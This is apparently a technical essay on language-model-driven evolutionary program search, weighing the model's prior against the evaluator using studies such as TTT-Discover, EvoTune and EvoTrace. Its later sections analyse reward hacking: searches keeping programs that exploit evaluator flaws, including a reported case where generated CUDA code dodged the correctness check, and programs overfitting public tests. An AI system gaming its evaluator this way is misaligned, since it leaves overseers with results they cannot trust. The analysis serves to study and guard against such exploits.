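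The biggest improvement on any single problem came from changing what the evaluator accepts. In the uncertainty inequality, the search looks for the best function of a certain form, described by a few coefficients. Every method improved the earlier bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more coefficients and wrote the function in a numerically more stable way. Every method then reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first. We can therefore learn little about selection from the original tie, because the problem's formulation limited all the methods.

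*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports the opposite result in a different field, mobile networking. A mobile network can divide its radio capacity into "slices" for different services, some of which have a guaranteed speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python programs that adjust the division as reception changes, and a simulator scored them. Prompting alone drew 64 independent programs. Evolution drew 16, then made 12 rounds of four edits, choosing each parent from the best four programs. Both methods ran ten times.

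Under new conditions, prompting alone averaged 0.158 and evolution averaged 0.327, on a scale where 0 is a simple fixed rule and 1 is a controller that knows the true state of every channel. The difference is about 2.1 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Prompting gained little after the first draws, while evolution was still improving at the end.

This experiment doesn't isolate selection either. Evolution's prompts included the parent's score and a summary of its performance, so some of the gain may come from this feedback. The budgets allowed equal numbers of proposals, but evolution probably cost more because its prompts were longer.

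### Two readings of a strong prior-only baseline

If independent sampling does as well as evolution, the prior may already cover the good region, so selection has little to add, or selection may be ineffective. In the first case, the designer can save money by sampling independently. In the second, the designer needs a better selection rule, mutation step or evaluator.

The share of good programs under the prior separates the two cases. If 1% of independent programs are good, 500 draws include at least one in 99.3% of runs, so no other method can do noticeably better. If one in 100,000 is good, 500 draws include one in only 0.5% of runs, and an evolutionary search with the same success rate gained nothing from selection.

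Gideoni and colleagues' results seem to include an example of each. On the distance-ratio problem, all three methods slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published value, which suggests that the prior covers the good region. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, sampling found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, although mathematicians had reached 592 before AlphaEvolve. The prior didn't cover the good region at this budget, and selection didn't help reach it.

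In the network study, the prior seems to have been poor and selection useful. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari also tested a simpler version with two slices. None of the 144 programs that two models wrote from the prompt alone beat the best fixed division of capacity, but an evolved program did. Zero successes in 144 draws suggests that programs that beat that division have a prior probability below about 2%.

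Several differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting results. The mathematical searches used a stronger model and produced hundreds of programs per problem, compared with 64 in the network study. Programs in the mathematical searches could also run their own numerical optimisation for up to five minutes, so even a mediocre program might find a good answer.

Comparing evolutionary search with independent sampling measures only what fitness adds during the search, because independent sampling also uses the evaluator to pick the program to report. With 2,000 draws, picking the best one can move the distribution of the reported program up to 6.6 nats from the prior in KL divergence. A strong baseline therefore doesn't show that the evaluator is irrelevant.

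### Swapping the proposer

Given the same start and enough proposals, different models should end in roughly the same place if the evaluator decides the outcome. If the prior decides it, they should end in different places, and we should be able to predict where each model ends from what it writes without a parent.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks in route planning, prompt writing, equation discovery and bin packing. (This is a different group from the one behind *Verbalized Particle Posterior*.) Each model ran twice on each task. For a given task, all models started from the same population and made up to ten proposals in each of 30 generations. Most of the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, were old by 2026 standards.

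The models' average scores spread further apart during the search, from a range of 44.5 to 56.9 on a 100-point scale after one generation to a range of 59.3 to 81.6 after 30. Some widening is unsurprising because the shared starting population kept the early scores close together, but the models showed no sign of converging on a result fixed by the evaluator. However, each run had at most 300 proposals, so the weaker models may only have been slower to improve.

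Zhang and colleagues also measured each model's *zero-shot* ability, its best score among 12 answers written from the task description alone. These answers are a small sample from p0. Zero-shot ability explained 10% of the variation in final scores. The *breakthrough rate*, the share of generations that beat the best score so far, explained 20%, and the two together explained 25%.

The bin-packing results show that a model's zero-shot score, a measure of its prior, can be a poor predictor of its final score. Eight of the 15 models had the same zero-shot score, 31.5, but their final scores ranged from 48.5 to 92.0. The highest of these came from a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. It also had the best final average over all tasks, although six models, including GPT-4o, had higher average zero-shot scores.

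The ability to improve a given parent is a property of the mutation kernel Q. Zhang and colleagues measured it with the *local refinement rate*, the share of valid children that score better than their parents. Zero-shot ability, which is a property of the prior p0, explained 20% of the variation in final scores when combined with the average size of an edit. Adding the refinement rate raised this to 37%, and zero-shot ability then no longer had a statistically clear effect of its own. Novelty, measured as the distance from all earlier candidates, explained almost none of the variation.

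These figures probably overstate the importance of the kernel as a separate cause. A run that keeps improving on its parents or its own record will usually end with a high score, so both rates partly measure the result they are used to predict.

Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by mixing models. They took a model that often improved its parents and replaced some of its proposals with those of a model that had similar zero-shot ability but improved its parents less often. As the weaker refiner's share rose, final fitness fell sharply in route planning and bin packing, and less consistently in prompt writing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a designer who samples only from p0 can miss much of the proposer's influence.

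Swapping the proposer can also change what the final program does. In the two-slice network test, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari ran searches with Claude and with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a guaranteed slice's signal is too weak to reach its target speed, the best response is to release the slice's capacity to other users. The Claude-evolved controller does this. The Gemini-evolved controller contains code for it, but a bug stops that code from ever running, and selection by the same kind of evaluator had not removed the bug. On real equipment with a weak signal, other users got 229 megabits per second with the Claude-evolved controller and 39 with the Gemini-evolved one.

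In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) compared a language model's rewrites with random edits in a search for programs that generate artificial training data. A small neural network trains on this data before learning from real text or code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a first program and rewrote it over nine further rounds, and the search kept a rewrite only if it did at least as well as the best so far. Across four datasets, the rewrites lowered the network's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by an average of 0.155 compared with the first program. Random edits to the same first program, also with selection, lowered it by only about 0.015.

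The model wrote the first program before it had any feedback, and that program didn't determine the outcome. Selection also achieved little without the model's edits, but ten rounds are very few for a blind search, and the random edits could only reweight, remove or duplicate existing rules. A comparison with the best of ten independent first programs would help separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of having ten attempts.

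### Examining what the edits do

A search's final score doesn't show how it reached its best program. Pelleriti and colleagues' EvoTrace dataset records 121 runs of 100 iterations each, covering four evolutionary systems, five models and 16 tasks. The best program was typically six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests, so most proposals were on branches that didn't lead to it.

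A language model sorted the edits into nine types, such as tuning numbers, replacing the algorithm or fixing a bug. If selection strongly determines what the winners contain, the edits in their ancestry should differ from the average proposal. The difference was modest. Efficiency improvements were 1.42 times as common in the winners' ancestry as among all edits (a shift of 0.35 nats), and number tuning was 1.27 times as common (0.24 nats). However, the types are broad, and selection may act mostly within them, for example by keeping the few tuning edits that work.

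Number tuning was the most common type of edit but not the most useful. Edits that added or removed an external library had 3.6 times the odds of raising the score, but the analysis contained only 104 of them. Efficiency improvements and changes of algorithm had odds ratios of about 1.6. The figure for libraries is the least certain, because library edits were the only type on which the automatic labels agreed poorly with a human's.

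The mix of edits can change greatly while the evaluator stays the same. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues measured the share of changed lines that were deleted lines brought back with different numbers. The share was 44% for Gemini 3 Flash and 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For DeepSeek's reasoning model, it was 20% when the model replied with a list of changes and 2% when it rewrote the whole program, so the output format alone can substantially change the mutation kernel.

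Across all runs, about 30% of added lines repeated lines that an earlier edit in the same ancestry had deleted, and this share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues call these lines identical in their main text, but according to their appendix the figure also includes lines that differ only in numbers or comments. We would expect such repetition if the model's prior strongly influenced the mutations, because the model would keep generating the lines to which it assigns the highest probability. But the repetition doesn't prove this, since restoring a line can also be the right way to undo a bad edit.

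In another experiment, Pelleriti and colleagues measured how much information from the evaluator the search had left unused. They took 36 programs from partway through runs, had a model list the adjustable numbers in each, and tuned those numbers with *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next settings to try. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs with only 24 evaluations each.

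Of 15 tuned programs compared with the best program from the entire original run, 13 were at least as good. In the most extreme case, on a Heilbronn problem, evolution reached 0.521 in 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program from the same run gave 0.886. The evaluator could distinguish better programs close to the ones the search already had, but the search had failed to find them, so the weakness was in the sampler rather than the evaluator.

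Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari found a similar missed opportunity when they read the code of one evolved controller. It overestimated a slice's transmission rate about fivefold when reception was good, and correcting a single number raised its score from 0.32 to 0.73. In cases like these, the language model seems to supply a workable structure, and an ordinary numerical optimiser would then use the evaluator more efficiently than further edits by the model.

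### Scrambling fitness or disguising the task

A designer can scramble fitness by shuffling the scores among the programs in each generation before choosing parents. Selection is then as strong as before but carries no information about quality, so the search drifts towards the mutation prior π. The designer keeps the true scores separately to judge the programs at the end. If the shuffled search does as well as the normal one, selecting for fitness contributed nothing.

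Both versions should leave scores out of the prompt, because false scores could lead the model to imitate bad programs. A separate comparison can measure the effect of feedback by selecting on true scores in both versions and showing those scores to the model in only one.

None of the studies discussed here shuffled the scores. Sequential conditioned sampling comes close because it picks earlier programs at random, but it still shows the model their true scores. SMCEvolve's ablations include a similar test, in which choosing parents uniformly lowered the circle-packing score.

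Disguising the task, by rewording or rearranging the problem so that the correct answer is less familiar, changes the prior but leaves every candidate's fitness the same. If the disguise makes the right design 1,000 times less likely under the prior, independent sampling needs 1,000 times as many draws to find it. In the tilted distribution, the design's fitness advantage must grow by 6.9/β to keep the same odds against its competitors. If an evolutionary search still finds the design in about as many draws as before, the search wasn't relying on the prior to supply it.

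Prompt wording can have a large effect on the prior. When Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari stated the facts about the network confidently, 13 of 20 initial programs included a rule for releasing capacity from a slice with a weak signal. With more hedged wording, only three of 20 did, a difference of about 2.4 nats in log-odds. Neither wording led the model to set the rule's threshold correctly, but evolution found a controller with a working threshold by testing candidates.

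LLM-SRBench, a benchmark that Shojaee and colleagues published in 2025, tests equation discovery with problems designed to be harder to answer from memory. Some rearrange well-known physics equations into unfamiliar forms, and others add invented terms to familiar equations. A low score doesn't by itself show that the prior dominates, because an unfamiliar equation may also be harder to fit to the data. To separate these explanations, one would need to run the same search on familiar and disguised equations of equal complexity. Classical genetic programming would be a useful control because it isn't pretrained on physics texts. If it performs equally well on both versions but the language-model search does much worse on the disguised one, the prior is the likely cause.

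Zhang and colleagues have some indirect evidence from equation discovery, the only kind of task in their study where models with higher zero-shot scores didn't generally finish higher. This may mean that testing against data can correct a poor first guess, or the final scores could have been too close together for a correlation to show.

### Swapping the evaluator

This test follows directly from the definition of prior-dominated, which asks whether a different evaluator would change the outcome. The designer runs the same model, prompt and selection rule with two evaluators, A and B, and then scores both sets of final programs on A. Let S(A) be the average score on A after a search with A, S(B) the average score on A after a search with B, and S(0) the average score on A of programs from the prior. The share of the improvement that depends on using A is

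D = [S(A) − S(B)] / [S(A) − S(0)]

If the three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, D is 0.25, so a search with the other evaluator would have produced three-quarters of the improvement. A value near zero can mean that the proposer dominates or that A and B reward the same things. The evaluators should therefore differ in something specific, such as whether they reward saving time or saving memory. The prompt must not name the evaluator in use, because that would change the proposer as well.

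A small bonus can measure the balance for one feature of the programs. The designer adds an amount b to the fitness of every program with the feature in one set of runs, and subtracts b in another. If the populations follow a tilted distribution with the same β in both, the log-odds of the feature are

with the bonus: L + βb

with the penalty: L − βb

The average of the two measurements is L, the log-odds without any bonus. Half their difference is βb, so the designer doesn't need to know β in advance.

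In the earlier example, some of the fast routines for solving linear equations check for nearly unsolvable inputs. Suppose 50% of the final routines include the check when the evaluator rewards it, and 1.2% when the evaluator penalises it by the same amount. The odds of including it are then 1 to 1 and 1 to 81. The average log-odds are −2.2, which recovers the proposer's odds of nine to one against the check, and the bonus is worth 2.2 nats. Repeating the measurement with bonuses of different sizes would also test the theory, since doubling the bonus should double the shift in log-odds.

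None of the studies discussed here includes a clean swap of this kind. Gideoni and colleagues' new formulation of the uncertainty inequality led every method to a better bound, and their restrictions on other problems led every method to a worse one. When they limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods reached the same lower total, 2.514. The searches clearly respond to such changes, but each change altered which solutions were allowed. These results therefore don't show how strongly fitness can redirect a search among solutions that were available all along.

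Gu and colleagues report a contrary result. On Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, a search that never used the puzzle in its evaluator produced training data that worked as well as data from a search that did. By the measure above, D would be close to zero. This could mean that Claude writes similar programs whatever the evaluator rewards, or that the same kinds of artificial data help with many tasks. The prompts also contained samples from the target dataset, so changing the target changed the proposer as well as the evaluator.

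A partial test that needs no new run is to score the programs from an existing run with a second evaluator. Pelleriti and colleagues did this for programming contests, where the search uses scores on public tests but private tests determine the real ranking. They examined 30 combinations of system and problem. In nine, the public and private scores both improved during the search. In another nine, the private score got worse while the public score improved, and in the rest the private score didn't change. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public ones. Where the private score fell, the evaluator influenced the outcome, but by steering the search towards peculiarities of the public tests.

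## Shifting the balance between evaluator and prior, and the risks of each shift

If the prior has too much influence on the search, a designer can select more strongly for fitness, change what the proposer tends to write or how it edits, or train it on the results. Some of these changes also make it easier for the search to exploit flaws in the evaluator, a risk that a strong prior reduces.

### Selecting more strongly

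Multiplying every score by a constant greater than 1, or sharpening the softmax that picks parents, raises β. A program that is unlikely under the prior then needs a smaller fitness advantage to be sampled as often as a likely one, though the relative odds of equally fit programs still match the prior.

A fixed β rarely suits a whole run, because improvements get smaller as the search goes on. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) found it hard to choose one constant for all their tasks. A large β made the early steps unstable, while a small one gave almost no signal later. Their system, TTT-Discover, generates groups of 64 attempts, each group from the same parent, and chooses a new β for each group. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), it sets β to the value at which the group's softmax weights are ln 2 nats from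 uniform.

If the scores in a group are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the divergence is β²σ²/2, so the rule sets β to about 1.18/σ. When σ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, β rises from 12 to 118. Selection therefore stays equally sharp as the scores converge, which is a drawback when the remaining differences are only measurement noise.

### Changing what the model is likely to write

A prompt can shift the odds of a particular design. A hint that makes a design 20 times more likely adds about 3 nats to its log-probability, which has the same effect as raising its fitness by 0.15 at β = 20. Unlike a higher β, a hint can also favor one of two equally fit programs.

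The starting program can have a similar effect. On the first autocorrelation inequality, where a smaller bound is better, AlphaEvolve had reached 1.50317. ThetaEvolve, another system that trains its proposer, started from AlphaEvolve's solution and improved the bound to 1.50314 with a function that looks very similar. Yuksekgonul and colleagues started from random functions instead and reached 1.50287 with a different construction. They usually avoid starting from the best known solution because it might keep the model from exploring more promising directions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point, since ThetaEvolve used a much smaller model.

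Reformulating the problem can help more than either change, as it did for the uncertainty inequality. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026), which evolves algorithms for cosmology, reformulates the problem by leaving numerical constants to an ordinary optimiser. When the language model introduces a new parameter, such as a smoothing scale, the system tunes it before computing the program's fitness. Without this step, the search might reject a good idea because the model guessed a bad value.

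In the tilted distribution, tuning replaces a program's fitness with the best fitness its structure can achieve. If the model picks a workable constant only one time in 20, tuning makes good versions of that structure 20 times more common. Tuning also requires extra evaluations. When MadEvolve cannot tune a program by following gradients, it limits the number of extra evaluations by tuning each parameter once, when it first appears, and then freezing it.

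### Recombining programs

Recombination changes the mutation kernel by building a child from two parents. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* that this lets a search reach texts the model would almost never write in one attempt.

Their argument uses the *surprisal* of a text, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. For a text of T tokens, this is the sum of the tokens' surprisals, and its average over the model's samples is the entropy H. The *typical set* contains the texts whose surprisal is within εT of H, for a small ε. Under Xu and colleagues' assumptions about how tokens depend on each other, the probability that a sample falls outside this set shrinks exponentially with T.

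Suppose, with made-up numbers, that texts have 1,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.5 nats each, so H is 500 nats. With ε = 0.1, the typical set runs from 400 to 600 nats. If the tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat, about 99.8% of samples fall in this range. Crossover might join the first half of one text to the second half of another. The model generated that second half to follow a different beginning, so its tokens may be much less likely after the new one. If they average 0.8 nats, the spliced text has a surprisal of 250 + 400 = 650 nats, which is outside the typical set.

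This explains how splicing can produce unusual candidates but not why they should be good. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and call their argument an intuition, "not a formal theory". Most texts outside the typical set are nonsense. A spliced candidate survives only because evolutionary systems leave the prior out of the acceptance rule. The full Metropolis–Hastings rule would multiply the acceptance probability by p0(y)/p0(x), which is e⁻¹⁵⁰ for a child 150 nats less probable than its parent. At β = 20, an improvement of 1 in fitness contributes a factor of only e²⁰.

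The argument doesn't apply directly to programs either. Joining pieces of two programs rarely produces working code, so for programs Xu and colleagues give the model both parents and ask it to combine them. The child is an ordinary sample from the model under a longer prompt. Like the child of any edit, it may be very improbable under p0.

Their system also changes the evaluator. It splits the task into subgoals, tests each one separately, and scores partial solutions by how many subgoals they meet. It then favours pairs of parents that meet different subgoals. They added the whole method to ShinkaEvolve and ran each system three times with GPT-5. The average rose from 2.478 to 2.623 on circle packing in a square and from 0.023 to 0.026 on a Heilbronn problem. The best circle-packing run with the method reached 2.632, slightly below the 2.636 that ShinkaEvolve alone reached in Gideoni and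 colleagues' test, so the benefit may depend on the budget and the configuration.

Xu and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately only on logic puzzles, where they used the search to find training examples for a small model. Removing recombination reduced accuracy. Removing the subgoals reduced it to about the level of a baseline without the search, or lower. Unusual candidates therefore seem to help only when the evaluator can identify which ones are worth keeping.

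### Collapse and diversity pressure

The prompt in an evolutionary search usually contains the results of earlier attempts, which can narrow the mutation kernel. *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 200 experiments of 1,000 steps each. In one task, recovering the equation of an oscillator from data, runs that didn't find a good equation early seldom found one later. Yan and colleagues call this *mode collapse*, in which the model keeps refining ideas already in its context. They suspect that the summaries of past experiments, most of them failures, bias the model towards similar proposals.

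Their system keeps a list of broad ideas separate from the experiments under each idea, and prunes both. To detect when progress stalls, it measures the share of the remaining gap to a target that each improvement closes, so reducing an error from 0.5 to 0.4 counts the same as reducing it from 0.05 to 0.04. When a moving average of this share falls below a threshold, the system returns to an earlier point, usually near the start, and deletes everything after it from the context.

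Yan and colleagues added these parts one at a time, with ten runs for each version. Managing the context improved the average and the best runs, but the worst runs still made little progress. Going back eliminated those bad runs and made the best ones slightly worse. Letting a stalled population borrow from a more successful one improved the average again. The improvement in the worst runs fits the idea that old context keeps the search stuck, since going back deletes that context. But going back also gives a run a fresh start, which could help regardless of what caused the stall.

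*VendiEvolve* keeps dissimilar programs in the context of later mutations and reports better final circle packings. A small calculation shows what such pressure does to the balance. Suppose the objective J(p) gains a bonus of λ times the entropy of the population's distribution over designs. Setting the derivative to zero, as before, gives

p(x) ∝ [p0(x) exp(βR(x))]^a, with a = 1/(1 + λβ)

This is the original tilted distribution raised to the power a, which is below one. With λβ = 1, a is one half, so odds of nine to one between equally fit designs fall to three to one. But the bonus weakens the effect of fitness by the same factor, so an unlikely design needs the same fitness advantage as before to become as probable as a likely one. To weaken only the prior, the designer has to raise β at the same time. Doubling β while keeping λβ at 1 restores the original effect of fitness and halves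 the prior's original effect on the log-odds.

### Training the proposer on its own successes

Training on the results of the search changes the model's weights, and therefore both p0 and the mutation kernel. EvoTune (Surina et al.) alternates between a search like FunSearch and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of outputs, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

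EvoTune samples several programs from each prompt and pairs those in the better-scoring half with those in the worse half. It also pairs programs that crash with ones that run. It drops pairs whose better program scores below a threshold, which it adjusts during the run. It trains on high-scoring programs from the whole search, not only recent ones, to keep the training data varied.

Surina and colleagues tested three small models, with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters, on bin packing, finding short routes through cities, and placing blocks on a grid. The table shows how far the best 50 programs fell short of the optimum after 22,400 samples, averaged over ten runs.

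| Model | Method | Bin packing | Routes | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Search only | 4.35 | 2.565 | 0.148 |
| Llama | EvoTune | 3.73 | 2.554 | 0.126 |
| Phi | Search only | 3.60 | 2.583 | 0.125 |
| Phi | EvoTune | 3.12 | 2.551 | 0.115 |
| Granite | Search only | 3.33 | 2.534 | 0.111 |
| Granite | EvoTune | 3.18 | 2.504 | 0.105 |

Training helped in all nine comparisons, and the advantage carried over to new test problems. But the choice of model mattered at least as much. Granite without training beat the trained Llama on every task and the trained Phi on two of the three. The comparison also gives both methods the same number of samples, so it doesn't count the compute used for training. Surina and colleagues report that nearly every training run raised the average score of the programs, but improving the best programs took careful tuning.

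TTT-Discover trains a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on a single problem. At each of 50 steps, the model makes 512 attempts, starting from earlier solutions with good scores or few previous tries. Training then raises the probability of each attempt in proportion to its weight

w = exp(βR) / average of exp(βR)

This weight is the ratio of the model's tilted distribution to its current one, so each step moves the model towards a tilted version of itself. A separate penalty pulls the model back towards its original parameters. A run costs about $500.

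The table compares TTT-Discover with two methods that use the same model and the same number of attempts (25,600) but don't train the model. The last column gives the running time, in microseconds, of a program that performs one step of protein structure prediction.

| Method | Erdős overlap (lower) | First autocorrelation (lower) | Second autocorrelation (higher) | Running time (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
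| Independent sampling | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 | 5,390 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 | not reported |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 | 1,161 |

On the programming task, TTT-Discover also beat the fastest human entry, which took 1,371 microseconds. On the Erdős problem, it barely improved on independent sampling, which itself beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, because TTT-Discover also reuses earlier solutions and independent sampling doesn't. OpenEvolve does reuse them, but its long prompts caused many of the model's replies to be cut off.

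A proposer that sees past scores can add its own tilt to the tilt from selection. A trained proposer also adds one, and the designer can't change it without retraining. The method of Hwang and colleagues keeps the proposer frozen and is more flexible, because the designer can choose the strength of the tilt after training a small model that predicts rewards.

### Anchored and re-based penalties

A penalty for diverging from the prior needs a reference model. An *anchored* penalty always measures divergence from the original model, while a *re-based* penalty measures it from the model that the previous round produced. The difference grows from small after one round to large after ten.

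Let each round of training reach its ideal result with a penalty weight of 1/Δβ. If the penalty is anchored, every round has the same optimum,

p(x) ∝ p0(x) exp(Δβ·R(x))

and further rounds change nothing. If the penalty is re-based, each round multiplies the previous result by exp(Δβ·R(x)), so after m rounds

p(x) ∝ p0(x) exp(mΔβ·R(x))

This is the optimum of a single round with an anchored penalty 1/m as strong. With Δβ = 10, an anchored model asked for a circle packing would write a hybrid 0.9% of the time after any number of rounds. For a re-based model, the share would grow as it does under repeated selection without mutation, reaching 89% after three rounds. The re-based model stays close to its predecessor in each round, but nothing limits its total distance from the original.

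Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, measured this accumulation, though not in evolutionary search. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to choose from a short list either the next safety test to run or the next checkpoint in a physics problem. After each of eight rounds, they replaced the reference model with the newly trained one. Ideal training would have raised the inverse temperature by 2.7 per round, to 21.3. (Their β is the penalty weight, which is the reciprocal of the inverse temperature.) The measured choices fitted an inverse temperature of only about 7 for the safety tests and 6 for the physics problem.

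So the tilt accumulated at only about a third of the ideal rate, because each round made a limited number of updates. With one fitted constant per task, the formula's predictions correlated with the changes in the model's choices at 0.76 and 0.89. These tasks have only 8 and 12 options, so the model could try every option many times. But in program search, a re-based model may stop writing a rare design before the design's fitness can raise its probability, and later rounds then start from a model that no longer writes it.

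EvoTune uses an anchored penalty and restarts every round of training from the original weights. TTT-Discover keeps training the same weights but penalises divergence from the original ones. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, this penalty is optional, and without it the objective does not keep the model near its starting point.

The direction of the divergence matters as well. EvoTune penalises the *forward* divergence KL(p0 ‖ p), which averages the log-ratio under the original model, instead of KL(p ‖ p0). Surina and colleagues chose it to preserve variety, and in a test on bin packing it found better programs than the usual direction. Its optimum is no longer an exponential tilt. Maximising average fitness minus (1/β)·KL(p0 ‖ p) gives

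p(x) = p0(x) / (β[μ − R(x)])

where μ is a constant above the highest fitness that makes the probabilities sum to one.

In the circle-packing example at β = 10, the optimum under the forward divergence gives the grid 18%, the optimiser 3% and the hybrid 79%, compared with 54%, 45% and 0.9% under the usual penalty. The forward divergence strongly discourages the model from abandoning programs that the original model often writes, but hardly discourages it from making a very rare program common. This is useful if the rare program is a discovery, but harmful if it exploits the evaluator. EvoTune's training may stay far from this optimum because it learns from a limited set of pairs and uses a strong penalty.

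### When a stronger tilt selects an exploit

An *exploit* is a program that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator. Suppose the prior probability of an exploit is h, that of an honest good solution is g, and the exploit scores higher by Δ. By the exchange rate between probability and fitness, the exploit becomes more probable than the honest solution once

β > ln(g/h)/Δ

With h = 10⁻⁶, g = 10⁻³ and Δ = 0.5, the threshold is 13.8. The table also includes ordinary programs, which make up the rest of the prior. The three types score 0, 0.5 and 1.

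| | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 13.8 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8% | 85.4% | 33.3% | 0.2% |
| Honest | 1.2% | 12.7% | 33.3% | 4.3% |
| Exploit | 0.01% | 1.9% | 33.3% | 95.5% |

Honest solutions never make up more than a third of this distribution, because ordinary programs outnumber them below the threshold and exploits outnumber them above it. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, with h = 10⁻⁹, the exploit's threshold would be 27.6, and at β = 20 honest solutions would have 94% of the probability. A useful range of β therefore exists only if exploits are rare enough compared with honest solutions. The upper end of this range is usually unknown because h is.

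A short search may never find the exploit. With h = 10⁻⁶, 25,600 independent draws include an exploit in only about 2.5% of runs. But in those runs, a search that reports its highest-scoring program will report the exploit, whatever β is. Editing can make exploits more common than they are under p0, for example if a program that already caches its results is one small change away from returning a stored answer. If the model is also trained on successes, an exploit that enters the training data becomes more likely in every later round.

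In February 2025, Sakana AI published the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors. Sakana AI reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. After outside users questioned the results, the company acknowledged that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let programs avoid the check for correct output in a number of cases. The case shows that such a search can find and keep an exploit, but it does not show how likely the model was to write the exploit without selection.

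When Yan and colleagues later tested their system on similar tasks, they modified the benchmark's timing script to close known loopholes. The boundary between an exploit and a good solution can be unclear. TTT-Discover's fast program stores intermediate values at reduced precision, and the evaluator rewarded its speed without testing for numerical instability. The competition's organisers judged the technique fully within the rules, but warned that it could cause such instability in full workloads.

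### How much protection the prior gives

The tilted distribution can't raise the probability of any event by more than a factor of exp(βΔ_R), where Δ_R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible fitness. This follows from the bound on p*(x)/p0(x) in the convergence theorem for sequential Monte Carlo. With Δ_R = 1 and β = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so an exploit with a prior probability of one in a billion stays below 0.003%. At β = 20, the factor is about 485 million, and the bound on the exploit's probability rises to almost one half.

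Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a rule that limits this factor directly. A *quantilizer* samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted base distribution, so no event becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution. Taylor proves that the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution, for any non-negative measure of harm, even an unknown one.

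In the example with h = 10⁻⁶, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 picks an exploit 0.1% of the time and an honest solution otherwise. It does much better than any exponential tilt because it ignores how far the exploit's score exceeds the others. Exploits become more common as q shrinks, making up 10% of choices at q = 10⁻⁵ and all of them at q = 10⁻⁶. Keeping the top fraction of a population applies the same rule if the population is sampled from the prior. Repeating this selection weakens the guarantee, since three rounds of keeping the top tenth correspond to q = 0.001.

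The exponential bound fails when scores have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this problem for a reward equal to the true value plus an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy, but no higher true value. Z is then infinite for every positive β, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

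Suppose that in a speed test, an exploit with prior probability h = 10⁻⁶ appears to run 10,000 times faster than the reference, while honest programs roughly match the reference. Raising the exploit's probability to 1% adds about 100 to the average score but only 0.08 nats to the divergence from the prior. A penalty on average divergence barely increases, because 99% of the distribution stays almost the same.

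Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty does raise the true value if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, but those models were trained to predict human preferences. An evaluator that divides by a measured running time could behave quite differently. A designer can restore the bound by capping the scores, though exp(βΔ_R) is a useful limit only if the cap is low.

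Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell raise a different objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). Penalising a policy for leaving the distribution of a language model that imitates people may not keep its behaviour close to what trustworthy people would do. An imitator that is uncertain about people must give some probability to many things they would never do, especially in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues show theoretically that a policy can then obtain nearly maximal reward with only a small KL divergence from the imitator, even if the trusted people would never have acted that way. They say current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, though their experiment with a fine-tuned language model gave some evidence that it could matter in practice.

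For program search, this means that h is the model's probability of writing an exploit, not a careful programmer's. If a careful programmer would write it with probability 10⁻¹² and the model with probability 10⁻⁶, the threshold in the example is 13.8 instead of 41.4. Late in a run, the prompt may contain programs unlike anything in the training data, and the model probably imitates careful programmers less reliably then. Cohen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, so applying their work to evolutionary search is an inference.

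### What a strong prior carries into the results

Lowering β or strengthening an anchored penalty makes exploits less likely, but it also preserves more of the model's habits. Habits that the evaluator doesn't measure, such as leaving out the check in the routines for solving linear equations, can persist even under strong selection.

The closest direct evidence is the bug that survived selection in the network controller Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari evolved with Gemini. It shows that a fault the evaluator misses can reach the final program, but not that Gemini tends to write that fault, because each model produced only one final controller.

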